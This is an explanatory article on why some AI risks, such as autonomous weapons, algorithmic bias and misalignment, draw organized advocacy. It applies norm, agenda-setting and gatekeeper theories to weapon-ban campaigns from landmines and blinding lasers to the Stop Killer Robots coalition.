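# Why some AI risks attract organized advocacy and others do not

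## How researchers explain which causes get campaigns

Artificial intelligence (AI) creates or worsens many dangers, and some attract far more organized advocacy than others. An international coalition lobbies against autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without human intervention. Civil rights groups fight algorithmic bias, in which an automated system can systematically disadvantage a group, for instance by race or sex. A younger protest movement warns of catastrophic misalignment, the risk that very capable AI pursues goals its makers did not intend, with disastrous and perhaps irreversible results. Almost nobody campaigns on some other risks that experts rate as serious. Political scientists studied the same unevenness in human rights, public health and arms control long before it appeared in AI, and their theories help compare the AI cases.

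The severity of a problem does not predict very well whether it will attract a campaign, although it matters somewhat, since few people organize against trivial problems. The political scientist Richard Price has argued that chemical weapons are no more terrible than many others, yet states singled them out for a special taboo. Children born of wartime rape, by contrast, had no campaign from human rights organizations, though many reportedly face stigma, abandonment or statelessness, and some are killed as infants. A Norwegian research project estimated in 2001 that 500,000 people then alive were "children born of war", a category that also includes children of sexual exploitation by soldiers and peacekeepers. In *Done at Last, Done at Last, Thank God Almighty…*, Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst who has studied neglected causes closely, treats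 children born of wartime rape as a group that advocates passed over regardless of the merits of its case.

### Three outcomes that come apart

Talk of a "successful" campaign usually runs together three outcomes that need separate evidence.

Campaign uptake, or issue adoption, means that established organizations commit staff, money or their name to an issue. Researchers can trace it through coalition membership lists, job titles, budgets and published reports. Non-adoption is harder to document because organizations seldom announce what they have decided to ignore. A researcher has to show that somebody was pressing the issue and that the leading organizations in the field still did not take it up. The cause of children fathered by foreign soldiers is one such case. *Governing the global agenda* (Carpenter, 2012) describes how activists from several countries met in Cologne in December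 2006 to plan strategy on the children's behalf.

Framing a problem means describing what is wrong, who is responsible and what should be done. A campaign's framing succeeds when journalists, officials or opponents begin to use it. News archives, parliamentary records and diplomatic statements all provide evidence of this, and opponents' words are the strongest evidence because opponents have no wish to help the campaign. For example, the United States explained at length why it had to keep using land mines in South Korea, which showed that it recognized an emerging rule against them, since it would otherwise have had no need to explain.

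Policy influence is a change in law or institutional practice that would probably not have happened without the campaign. Anyone can look up the change, but no document records what would have happened without the campaign. Getting a subject discussed is also different from getting a law passed. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) distinguishes the two, using "policy adoption" only for the point at which government selects one idea from among competing ones and formally enacts it.

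### How a new norm spreads between states

The best-known theory of the whole process is the norm life cycle, which Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink proposed in 1998. They define a norm as a shared judgement about how a certain kind of actor, here a state, ought to behave. It begins with norm entrepreneurs, people or groups who try to persuade others that a practice is wrong and needs a new rule. The standard example is Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker shaken by what he saw at the battle of Solferino in 1859. He and his colleagues had to persuade military commanders not to treat captured medical staff as spoils of war, and the organization he helped to found became the International Committee of the Red Cross.

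Entrepreneurs need an organization to work through. Some create one, as Dunant did, while others work inside an existing one, whose staff and habits then shape what they can promote. At the World Bank, for example, economists resisted norms about poverty and basic needs because they could not quantify many of the costs and benefits.

If the persuasion works, the norm reaches a tipping point, which past cases suggest rarely happens before about a third of all states have accepted it. It also matters which states accept it, because a weapons ban achieves less if the weapon's main producers reject it. A "cascade" follows, in which governments adopt the norm largely because other governments have. They want to look legitimate, to belong and to be well thought of, and activists and international bodies use those desires to influence them through praise, criticism and monitoring. In the last stage,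 internalization, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

Women's suffrage fits the scheme well. It took until 1930, 82 years after the Seneca Falls Conference, for twenty countries to give women the vote. About forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. Every country that made the change before 1930 did so under strong pressure from suffrage organizations at home, but later countries made it without any.

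Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledged that they had no theory of why norms reach a tipping point and could not predict where this would happen. Many norms never reach one. Later scholars added that the early models gave too little weight to resistance from people who defend the existing rule. The model is also limited for the present question because it starts with entrepreneurs who already have a platform, while much of the unevenness among causes arises earlier, when would-be campaigners are looking for one.

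### Which harms travel best

Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink studied advocacy networks, in which organizations, experts and officials working on related causes exchange information and support, often across borders. They argued that two kinds of demand do especially well in many cultures. One is for legal equality of opportunity, and the other is for the protection of vulnerable or "innocent" people from bodily harm, above all when a short causal chain links the injury to whoever caused it. A prisoner beaten by a guard is a much easier subject for a campaign than a farmer slowly impoverished by a trade rule, even if the rule ruins more lives.

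The best support for the idea that causes gain support when innocent people are harmed comes from comparing campaigns that shared many of the same activists. Many nineteenth-century campaigners against slavery and for women's votes also worked for temperance. Abolition and women's suffrage became international norms, but temperance never reached a tipping point, despite having a powerful organization behind it. One possible reason is that drinkers seemed to harm mainly themselves. Norms against smoking and drinking gained force much later, once people learned about second-hand smoke and fetal alcohol syndrome, which harm innocent bystanders. This evidence is only suggestive, because temperance also threatened a large industry and a popular pleasure, and either could explain its failure.

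New demands also do better when they attach to something people already accept. Scholars call this grafting. According to Price, the ban on chemical weapons held partly because people associated gas with poison, which states had already outlawed. Such links are rarely obvious, and someone has to argue for them.

### Kingdon's streams and windows

John Kingdon, who worked on domestic politics, put much more weight on timing. In the early 1980s, the prevailing view was that policy-making moved in an orderly sequence from problem to solution. Kingdon borrowed a messier model from the organization theorists Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen. In 1972 they had described universities and similar bodies as "organized anarchies" in which people come and go, preferences are unclear and time is short. Mucciaroni's *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process* reports that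 the evidence for Kingdon's version came from interviews with more than 240 participants in US federal policy-making, mainly in transport and health.

Kingdon described policymaking as three largely independent streams. In the problem stream, issues compete for officials' attention. In the policy stream, specialists inside and outside government develop proposals, often for years and without a particular crisis in mind. The political stream consists of elections, changes of government and the national mood. A subject moves onto the decision agenda when someone joins all three during a "policy window", a short period in which officials are paying attention, a workable proposal exists and they have the motive and opportunity to choose it. Kingdon called the people who join the streams policy entrepreneurs. *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, by Petridou, Sparf and colleagues,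 quotes his definition of them as "advocates for proposals or for the prominence of ideas". They overlap with norm entrepreneurs, but some only want a bill passed and don't aim to change anyone's sense of right and wrong.

A campaign usually has to start drafting its proposals before a scandal breaks, because attention often shifts to another problem before anyone can consider options from scratch (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016). Most opportunities for policy change pass before anyone uses them.

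Kingdon's book has been cited over 30,000 times, and its popularity is part of the problem. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited the core texts, but only 334 had abstracts that described applying, testing or examining the framework. They also repeat an earlier review's complaint that analysts use the same terms without agreeing on what they mean. The most problematic term is "window". If researchers identify windows only by looking back from laws that passed, they will find one for every law, and the theory can never be wrong. An informative account has to identify windows by other signs, such as a disaster, a change of government or a jump in news coverage, and count those that closed with nothing done.

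### Gatekeepers

Clifford Bob and Carpenter studied how a cause finds, or fails to find, an organization to take it up, a step that the other theories tend to skip. In *The Marketing of Rebellion* (2005), Bob compared local movements that sought help abroad, including the Zapatistas in Mexico and the Ogoni in Nigeria. Help went to groups that could present themselves in a way that matched what foreign organizations already stood for, not simply to those in greatest need. Groups with less skill or fewer contacts lost out. In effect, many movements compete for the support of a few large organizations, as sellers compete for buyers in a market.

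Gatekeepers are well-connected organizations whose decision to adopt an issue makes others treat it as legitimate. Carpenter developed the idea in *"Lost" Causes* (2014), a book about three campaigns that had differing success. Smyhora's (2015) review of the book gives the United Nations, the World Health Organization, Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International as examples. According to the review, Carpenter says that gatekeepers favour issues with an obviously vulnerable victim, an obviously guilty perpetrator, a clearly defined problem, a credible solution and some emotional appeal. They also prefer a new issue to differ from their existing work, but not so much that it seems foreign to them.

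The campaign against infant male circumcision faced nearly every kind of obstacle. Its activists presented the practice as a human rights violation, a position Amnesty International found hard to adopt without medical proof of harm. Their framing also made the babies' own parents the perpetrators. The World Health Organization and the joint UN programme on AIDS were promoting male circumcision to slow the spread of HIV, so any human rights body that joined the campaign would have been working against them. Activists were already campaigning against female genital mutilation, which most people in the field considered far more serious. Only some of these obstacles had to do with the practice itself, while the rest came from what neighbouring organizations were already doing.

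Smyhora mainly criticizes Carpenter for leaving out special interests. The book maps relations among the people who decide but does not show what they stood to gain or lose. This omission matters because an organization that depends on a donor may turn an issue down for reasons that nobody mentions in an interview.

### What practitioners told Carpenter

Much of the direct evidence on how gatekeepers choose causes comes from two sets of focus groups. *Studying Issue (Non)-Adoption in Transnational Advocacy Networks* (Carpenter 2007) used the earlier set to analyse how people in the human rights sector thought and talked about the stigma against children born of wartime rape. It cites a project report, Carpenter's *Protecting children born of sexual violence and exploitation in conflict zones*, which almost certainly describes the same discussions. According to the report, 29 humanitarian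 practitioners met in four groups of five to nine people in New York, Geneva and Pittsburgh between December 2004 and March 2005. The team recruited them by job and by referral from organisations such as UNICEF, the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch. Each group deliberately mixed specialists in child protection with specialists in sexual violence, and two researchers coded the transcripts separately.

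Moderators first asked in general terms what protection women and children need in and after war. Nobody in any group mentioned children born of rape. When the moderators then asked about them directly, many participants readily called the subject important and neglected. Sixty-five percent described the children as especially vulnerable to stigma or exclusion. Yet few could name a programme that served them, and most were relying on inference rather than experience. Simple ignorance of the problem cannot explain why nobody had raised it, because many participants recognized the harm as soon as they were asked about it.

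Some of them thought the children already came under existing categories, such as unaccompanied children or the under-fives. Others could not agree on who belonged in the category, or feared that publicity would deepen the stigma, as they believed the label "AIDS orphans" had done. They also disagreed over whether infanticide was a matter of child protection or of women's rights. These disputes help explain why the 2007 article concludes that whether an issue is adopted depends mainly on dynamics across issue networks, and less on those within any one network. An issue that touches two established fields can be left out of both, particularly if attention to the child might be awkward for those who speak for the mother.

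Carpenter returned to the question with Sirin Duygulu, Alexander Montgomery and Anna Rapp in *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (2014). This time the participants worked in human security, a field that covers threats to civilians from weapons and war to displacement, and the researchers asked how powerful organizations at the centre of the network select issues. The answers fell into five sets of factors:

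- attributes of the entrepreneur, meaning whoever brings the issue forward
- attributes of the adopting organization
- the broader political context
- attributes of the issue itself
- relations inside the network, between organizations and between their issues

Professionals tend to give standard explanations when asked general questions, but when participants judged specific candidate issues, they cited issue attributes (what kind of problem it is) and relations inside the network (whose area it falls in) much more consistently than other factors. This contrast is probably the most useful finding in the study. Carpenter put it more bluntly in a blog summary, writing that practitioners "pay lip-service" to a range of factors.

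Self-reports like these can show which considerations come readily to people in these jobs and which categories they think in. If no one mentions an issue before being prompted, that is fairly strong evidence that it is off the agenda. But self-reports cannot show that the reasons people gave were the ones that moved their organizations, since participants hear one another and may want to appear principled. The 29 participants were also chosen for their positions, so a figure such as 65 percent describes only this group and cannot be generalized to the profession. Interviews can also change what they are meant to measure. Carpenter acknowledged in *Kingdonian Activism?*, another blog post, that interviewing officials about a neglected issue and then presenting the results to them draws their attention to it.

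### Nine features to compare

Taken together, these theories suggest nine features on which AI risks can be expected to differ.

| Feature | What to ask of a case | Line of theory |
|---|---|---|
| Nameable victims | Can campaigners point to particular people whom an audience will see as innocent? | Keck and Sikkink; gatekeeper preferences |
| Harm already done | Has the damage happened, or is it a forecast? | Extension of the bodily harm claim |
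| Traceable responsibility | Does a short chain of causes lead from the injury to a known actor? | Keck and Sikkink |
| Fit with accepted rules | Is there a law or taboo onto which campaigners can graft the demand? | Grafting |
| Definable target | Could a lawyer write down exactly what the rule forbids? | Norm life cycle: clear, specific norms do better |
| Willing gatekeeper | Does a central organization have room for the issue beside its existing ones? | Bob; Carpenter |
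| Cost to powerful interests | What would companies, armies or leading states give up? | Norm life cycle: critical states |
| Winnable venue | Is there a council, court, legislature or treaty conference where supporters can prevail under its rules? | Kingdon's political stream |
| Available alternative | Can those who must stop do something else instead? | Kingdon's policy stream |

Much of the concern about AI is about anticipatory harm, which people forecast but which has not yet happened, or not at the scale they fear. A campaign against such harm tends to begin without three of the nine features: harm already done, victims who can be photographed, and someone to blame.

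The features probably do not affect all three outcomes equally. Victims and a clear culprit should help most with uptake and framing, which depend on winning over organizations and audiences. Cost and venue should matter more for policy, where opponents with money or a veto get involved. These are expectations, and the features overlap so much that researchers cannot measure the separate weight of each from a handful of cases. Close comparisons, such as the one Carpenter published in 2011 on weapons that did and did not attract campaigns, are better at separating them. Researchers have also begun to test such claims on AI through case collections and experiments.

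### Made features and sudden events

The features on a list like this are often partly the work of campaigners, not fixed properties of a problem. Opponents of female genital cutting made little progress while people called it "female circumcision", which invited comparison with a practice many societies value. They changed the word to "mutilation", campaigned against it as violence against women, and won many more supporters. The physical act was the same, but the victim, the wrong and the fit with existing rights had become easier to see. Price makes a similar argument about chemical weapons. The 2014 study adds that relations inside a network help shape how its members perceive an issue's attributes, so a gatekeeper's lack of interest can itself make a problem look vague.

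Explaining a campaign's success by its clear victims and definable target risks being circular, because a winning campaign has spent years establishing them. Researchers can partly address this by judging each feature as it stood before the campaign began, using outsiders' descriptions. Campaigns also can't always create these features. Activists against infant circumcision tried hard to establish a perpetrator but could not get around the fact that it was the parents.

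Events can also push an issue forward without most of these features. Carpenter acknowledges this in *"Lost" Causes*, though Smyhora objects that the book gives no examples and doesn't explain why some shocks work and others go unnoticed. One example is the Iraq war, which Andrew Yeo treats as the event that joined scattered national groups opposed to foreign military bases into a transnational movement. Carpenter, who discusses Yeo's research in *Not in Anyone's Backyard*, thought the movement would struggle to win over large organizations as long as it looked anti-American rather than like a response to a global problem. On that reading, the war united the activists but did not change the gatekeepers' position. Testing a claim about a trigger requires looking for similar shocks that produced no campaign, which proponents of such explanations rarely do.

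### Working out whether a campaign made the difference

With patience, researchers can observe whether advocacy groups take up an issue and whether others adopt their framing of it, but they have to infer whether a campaign influenced policy. The people best placed to describe that influence are also the least neutral, because campaigners need victories to show their funders and officials like to say that they acted on the merits.

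Researchers use process tracing to study a single case. They set out the decision step by step and work out what evidence each rival explanation should have left. If a campaign caused a law, officials should have met its representatives before taking their position, drafts should have moved towards the campaign's wording, and officials should have cited the pressure as a reason in internal papers. If the real cause was a court ruling or a rival party's bill, the evidence will look different. Some findings can nearly settle the matter. If a minister committed to the change before the campaign existed, the campaign cannot have caused that decision. A clause copied from an activist's draft, mistakes included, is hard to explain without the campaign's influence. Much of the evidence is weaker, and then researchers can conclude only that the campaign contributed, not how much.

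Counterfactual comparison estimates what would have happened without a campaign by examining a similar city, country or issue where nobody organized, or the same place at an earlier date. The result depends heavily on which case is chosen. James Mahoney and Gary Goertz proposed in 2004 that a negative case, one where the outcome did not occur, is informative only if the outcome was possible there, so a legislature with no power over a technology cannot be used to measure the effect of lobbying. Campaigners make the comparison harder by choosing places where they expect to win, because the law might have passed there anyway. A scandal can also produce both the campaign and the law, and the two will then appear together even if neither caused the other.

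The suffrage figures show that a local movement's claim to credit can depend on the date. Before 1930, no government had given women the vote without a local movement, so those movements have a strong claim. By 1945, governments with no such pressure at home were also adopting the reform, so a movement that won the vote that year has a weaker claim. But those later governments were following a norm that earlier campaigns elsewhere had built, and a study of one country would miss that influence.

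## Landmines, blinding lasers, depleted uranium and drones

Researchers developed much of the theory about gatekeepers by comparing weapons, and several people who now campaign against autonomous weapons learned to campaign by working on the same cases. Governments agreed to ban blinding lasers in 1995 and anti-personnel landmines in 1997. Other activists called unsuccessfully for bans on depleted uranium ammunition and armed drones, even though armies were already using both.

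### Landmines

Critics called landmines barbarous and cowardly when armies first used them in the nineteenth century, but the objections faded. For most of the twentieth century, mines were legal and ordinary weapons. Soldiers thought of them as defensive, and few people doubted that armies needed them.

Three organizations with field experience, Asia Watch, Physicians for Human Rights and the Women's Commission for Refugee Women and Children, started the movement to ban landmines with reports and public appeals. Data from field hospitals, some of which the Red Cross published, showed how many people mines were injuring and how widespread the problem was. Photographs showed individual victims who had lost limbs. Campaigners also counted the economic costs, including clearance, unsafe farmland and survivors' lost wages. They answered the military argument for mines with studies that found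 mines had little offensive value and hardly affected the outcome of wars. They also linked their demand to the taboo against weapons of mass destruction, which also kill indiscriminately. The campaign was selective in some of its claims, presenting civilians as the most likely victims although some data suggested otherwise.

Human Rights Watch helped launch the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992 and gave it money and access to officials. The Red Cross, which usually prefers discreet diplomacy, joined a public advocacy campaign for the first time. More than a thousand organizations eventually took part.

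The campaign first sought a ban through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty framework that makes decisions by consensus. A review conference in Vienna in autumn 1995 failed to agree on mines, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference of States Parties to Conventional Weapons Convention* (1995). Sessions the next year produced only restrictions, with different rules for "smart" mines, which deactivate themselves after a time, and "dumb" ones.

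In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted a strategy conference in Ottawa for 50 states and 24 observers. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), he ended it by inviting governments to return in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty. The negotiations that followed, known as the Ottawa process, had very different rules from the CCW. States could decide by a two-thirds majority if they could not reach consensus, and only those that had declared support for a ban had full voting rights. China, India and Russia stayed away. The United States took part and tried to weaken the text, but no single state could block it.

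On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty. It forbids members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, and gives them four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their land. It does not bind the powers that stayed out, so campaigners relied on stigma to influence them. In a 2015 post on Duck of Minerva, a political science blog, Carpenter reports one activist's version: "They may not join the treaty, but the treaty will join them." This proved partly true, since even the main holdouts largely avoided using the mines for years. According to Global Rift, 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, which held more than 55 million mines, and the number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024.

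The ban has weakened since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the treaty, which now has 162 members. Poland's withdrawal took effect in February 2026. Ukraine says it has "suspended" the treaty during the war, which legal experts say the text does not allow. Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes that figure mainly to Myanmar and Syria, so the withdrawals don't explain it. But the withdrawals suggest that governments had accepted the norm less deeply than it seemed, because five of them reconsidered the ban once a neighbour was laying mines on a large scale.

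### Blinding lasers

Blinding lasers are a more useful precedent for many AI risks, because campaigners won a ban on them when armies had hardly used them. The ban took a long time. Sweden first proposed one in 1973 and tried again with Switzerland at a Red Cross conference in 1986. Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, recalls that most governments knew nothing of the technology and thought such weapons were science fiction. She was a senior Red Cross lawyer and so an insider, but she is candid about how little interest her organization met.

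To find out whether the danger was real, the Red Cross held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. The experts examined whether armies were likely to acquire blinding lasers, what a beam does to the eye, how sudden blindness compares with other battle injuries and whether existing law already forbade blinding. Opponents argued that it was better to blind a soldier than to kill him. Many officials accepted that war should spare civilians but struggled with the idea of limiting harm to enemy soldiers, so the cause lacked the innocent victims who usually help a campaign.

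But everybody could imagine being blinded, and most people dreaded it. In September 1994 the Red Cross published a short brochure, *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?*, with soldiers blinded in the First World War on its cover. The picture linked an unfamiliar weapon to a well-known disability and to the existing taboo on gas. The World Medical Association, the World Blind Union and the Blinded Veterans Association joined the call for a ban.

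The effort to ban blinding lasers also benefited from the campaign against landmines. Governments had called the Vienna conference to deal with mines, and only persistent Swedish pressure kept open the possibility of adding a new protocol. The European Parliament and the Organization of African Unity endorsed a laser ban in June 1995 in resolutions on landmines.

By then the harm no longer looked remote. At an arms fair that spring, a Chinese company advertised a portable laser that could "injure or dizzy the eyes of an enemy combatant". The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could permanently blind people up to a kilometre away. Ratnasabapathy (1995) reported in *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* that the Red Cross could point to a probable early victim, an American soldier who lost the sight of an eye in the 1991 Gulf War after a flash from an Iraqi bunker. In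 May 1995 Human Rights Watch identified ten American laser programmes, many of them previously secret.

The United States was the main obstacle to a ban. In January 1995 its delegate told a preparatory meeting that the difficulties for legitimate lasers outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits". In July, 51 members of Congress wrote to the defense secretary in favour of a ban, and on 1 September, three weeks before the conference, the Pentagon reversed its position. *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995) quotes a senior official who said that blinding made many people uncomfortable and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. The Pentagon cancelled the rifle-mounted laser in October, although the Army had expected to spend $250 million on the programme.

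The final text covers much less than the Red Cross proposal, which would have prohibited blinding as a method of warfare. The protocol prohibits the use and transfer of lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, including those that also have another combat function. It does not forbid production, and armies may still use lasers for range-finding, guiding weapons and disabling optical equipment. Critics called the exception for optical equipment a serious loophole, because a laser fired at binoculars blinds the person holding them without damaging the binoculars. But the narrow wording left the strongest opponent with little to lose, which made consensus possible. The need for consensus had defeated the landmine ban in the same city during the same weeks. At a 2022 seminar held by the UN disarmament office, UNODA, the former head of the US delegation said that the limited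 scope had helped to win over reluctant states.

### Depleted uranium

Depleted uranium is natural uranium from which enrichment has removed much of the more radioactive isotope. Armies use it in shells that pierce tank armour because it is very dense. A coalition of activists began lobbying for a ban in 2003, arguing that dust from these shells endangers civilians. Doctors and residents in affected areas blamed the dust for cancers and birth defects.

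The Red Cross and Human Rights Watch had not made depleted uranium a priority by October 2014, when Carpenter wrote about it on Duck of Minerva. She thought this was mainly because the subject falls between health, the environment and arms control, and because central organizations like to have both personal testimony and statistics that connect a cause to an injury. There was plenty of testimony about depleted uranium but few large studies. The campaign's coordinator, Doug Weir, told her that uranium inside the body was certainly harmful and that the main question was how much of it civilians were exposed to. A chemist who commented on the post argued that the metal was a modest chemical hazard that people mistook for a radiological one, and that Iraq had more urgent uses for scarce money, such as food and clearing explosives. Weir replied that UN health and environment agencies agreed that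 contaminated sites needed attention, particularly because of children and scrap workers.

The activists also had less useful connections than landmine campaigners. According to Duck of Minerva's *Networks in Arms* (2012), landmine campaigners had close ties to Human Rights Watch and similar bodies, while opponents of depleted uranium were connected to the peace and environmental movements. The latter group's position later improved. The Norwegian government funded their travel and research from 2009, the Dutch peace group PAX brought them into disarmament circles, and they adopted the phrase "toxic remnants of war", modelled on the accepted category of explosive remnants. By 2014 this had won them allies and non-binding UN resolutions, but no treaty.

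### Armed drones

Armed drones had identifiable victims, heavy news coverage and a known user, the United States. They also had the attention of gatekeepers, so they are hard to explain with a theory that covers only whether gatekeepers adopt an issue. Nylen (2021), in *Targeting Drones*, studied 300 advocacy documents and interviewed 38 people to find out why activists never agreed on a common message despite working on the subject for well over a decade.

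Amnesty International and others asked governments to keep drone strikes within existing law, while groups such as Drone Wars UK and War on Want wanted to ban armed drones. The two demands are hard to combine, because a group that asks for lawful strikes accepts that some strikes can be lawful. Large human rights organizations had a reason to prefer the legal argument, because they could cite existing rules on unlawful killing, which apply to drones and piloted aircraft alike.

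The disagreement made it harder for the groups to act together. After an American drone killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in January 2020, a media adviser tried to arrange a joint statement. Some groups wanted to call the strike illegal, but Human Rights Watch and Amnesty hesitated. Other activists then suggested reissuing older statements, but the two organizations would not agree to that either. More than a month later, there was still no joint statement.

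Nylen also found that local activists could influence international organizations. Activists in Pakistan, where American strikes had killed people, were often sceptical of these organizations and regarded drones as one part of a larger problem. By choosing whether to work with a foreign group, they could strengthen or weaken its claim to speak for victims, which Nylen calls "inverse vetting". Gatekeepers can therefore adopt an issue and still be unable to unite its advocates behind one message.

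### Did the gatekeepers make the difference?

In *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, Carpenter (2011) compared landmines and blinding lasers with depleted uranium and autonomous weapons, which leading organizations were not then seriously campaigning to ban. She argued that the choices of highly connected organizations had an important influence on which weapons became advocacy issues, and that scholars had focused too much on norm entrepreneurs and states. Armed drones, which she did not include, are a useful test of her argument.

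| | Landmines | Blinding lasers | Depleted uranium | Armed drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of harm | Hospital data and many visible victims | Medical forecasts and hardly any victims | Testimony but few large studies | Known deaths in strikes |
| Central organizations | Campaigned for a ban | Campaigned for a ban | Had not made it a priority by 2014 | Worked on unlawful strikes |
| Military value | High in most armies' view | Low, by the Pentagon's account in 1995 | Pierces armour | High for the United States |
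| Result | Treaty in 1997 | Protocol in 1995 | Non-binding resolutions by 2014 | No common demand by 2021 |

The pattern fits her claim, but other explanations also fit parts of it. Scientific doubt plausibly explains the neglect of depleted uranium. The laser case shows that a campaign can succeed without a count of victims if experts agree on what the weapon would do to a person. Doubt about whether a weapon causes an injury therefore seems to hurt a campaign more than doubt about whether anyone will use it. But the gatekeepers produced some of the evidence themselves. The Red Cross organized the research on lasers and published hospital data on mines, and nobody with comparable resources did the same for depleted uranium. Such research might have strengthened the case for a ban, or shown that the risk was small.

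A weapon's military value explains government policy better than it explains which weapons advocates campaign against. Human Rights Watch took up landmines when most armies considered them indispensable, so their military value did not deter it. That value did affect which states signed the landmine ban treaty and which later left it. The Pentagon's low opinion of blinding lasers surely made it easier to reverse its policy, but it announced that opinion after months of pressure and shortly after the Army had ordered its first batch. The campaign may have helped to lower the value that officials put on the weapon.

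It is harder to rule out that gatekeepers choose causes that would win anyway. They look for clear evidence and a short causal chain, which would help a cause whoever adopted it. The timing of their decisions helps test this. Human Rights Watch published its laser report in May 1995, when 25 countries had already spoken in favour of a protocol, so it may have been backing a likely winner. That cannot explain the Red Cross's decision to begin its work in 1989, when hardly any government was interested. A landmine ban did not look likely in 1992 either.

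Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2019) suggests in *Targeting lethal weapons* that individual staff members also shape these choices by steering organizations towards issues that suit their expertise and careers. If that is right, adoption depends partly on who happens to work where, and central organizations have more independent influence than they would if they only chose issues that were already likely to succeed. A cleaner test of that influence would be a weapon that stayed much the same while a gatekeeper changed its position on it. Autonomous weapons came close in 2012, when Human Rights Watch took them up a year after Carpenter had listed them among the neglected cases.

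## How autonomous weapons gained a campaign

In the spring of 2011, when Carpenter counted autonomous weapons among the neglected causes, no non-governmental organization (NGO) had them formally on its agenda. By May 2013, 29 organizations had joined a campaign to ban them, and governments were discussing them at the United Nations. There had been no battlefield disaster in between, and campaigners still could not point to a victim, so a rise in the number of people harmed cannot explain why the large organizations changed their minds.

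### From four academics to a coalition

Scholars had been warning about autonomous weapons since about 2004. In 2007 Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield with no experience of advocacy, began calling on governments to agree on a code of conduct for robotic weapons. Two years later he and three other academics, Jürgen Altmann, Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow, founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). They asked the big disarmament organizations for support and did not get it. In a Duck of Minerva post previewing her 2014 book, Carpenter writes that the subject bemused senior campaigners in 2009. "You don't need a norm for science fiction," one of them said. They pointed out that no army had deployed such weapons and that people in war zones faced far worse threats.

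The first step came in September 2011, when Jakob Kellenberger, the president of the Red Cross, discussed autonomous weapons in a speech on new technologies. In October, Human Rights Watch included the subject in an internal planning memo. Mary Wareham of its arms division told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and her co-author Laura Breen that the memo circulated in the office for about a year "with no particular urgency". On 5 March 2012, Article 36, a small group founded the year before by two veterans of the campaign against cluster bombs, became the first NGO to call publicly for a ban. Human Rights Watch then began work on a report, *Losing Humanity*, which it published on 19 November 2012 with its own call for a ban.

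Accounts of the founding meeting differ. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaigner's Kit* (2019) dates the coalition to October 2012 and lists ICRAC among its seven founders. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen put the meeting in New York on 17 November. Their list of seven does not include ICRAC, and Wareham says Human Rights Watch invited it afterwards. If so, the academics who had worked on the issue for years joined a coalition whose goal others had already set.

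The campaign launched publicly in London on 23 April 2013, with a friendly-looking robot handing out bumper stickers near Parliament. A photograph in Robohub's *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013) shows Sharkey with Jody Williams, who had won the Nobel Peace Prize for her work against landmines. In May, the UN Human Rights Council took up a report in which Christof Heyns, its expert on unlawful killings, asked every state to declare a moratorium on the weapons. Before the end of the year, the members of the CCW had also agreed to discuss the weapons. The coalition, now called Stop Killer Robots, had 160 member organizations by May 2020 and now reports more than 250.

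### Why the large organizations changed their minds

Carpenter credits the gatekeepers. Academics had lobbied for seven years with little result, but other organizations joined within months after the Red Cross acknowledged the issue and Human Rights Watch took the lead. Replying to a reader of her post, she added that the way campaigners connected the issue to armed drones, which were already controversial, also mattered.

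Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen read the same events differently. They point out that Kellenberger's speech was hardly a call to action, since he noted that nobody had yet turned the research into weapons and asked his audience to consider that such systems might one day cause fewer civilian casualties. In their view, Human Rights Watch, a powerful organization, was following a smaller one, Article 36. It moved when it did because Article 36 had got ahead of it, and whoever moved first would decide how everyone else talked about the issue.

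The memo fits neither account perfectly. It appeared at Human Rights Watch a month after Kellenberger's speech and five months before Article 36 spoke out, so rivalry cannot be why the organization first considered the issue, though it may well be why it stopped hesitating. The Human Rights Watch report brought in many other organizations, which Article 36's announcement had not done. Carpenter seems to be right about what made the campaign large, even if she gives Article 36 too little credit for the campaign's timing.

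The small circle of disarmament professionals explains the campaign's demand for a ban better than its timing. Seven of the eight organizations on the first steering committee had worked closely on landmines or had leaders who had. Wareham had helped Williams coordinate the landmine campaign and later worked on cluster bombs and small arms. People with this background knew how to demand a prohibition. ICRAC had favoured regulation, which would have meant long technical arguments about degrees of autonomy. "We don't do arms control," Wareham told the two researchers, describing her organization's work as humanitarian disarmament instead.

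Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen also argue that new campaigns tend to start when an old one ends and frees people and money. The campaign against autonomous weapons does not fit this pattern, because many of the same people were already busy with campaigns against nuclear weapons and the use of explosives in towns. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen treat it as a premature launch, in which organizations hurried to keep control of an issue before they had the resources to pursue it. There were signs of strain by 2017. Wareham said that funding was "dropping off". On the disarmament website of one steering committee member, the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, the phrase "killer robots" appeared 28 times and "nuclear ban negotiations" 228 times.

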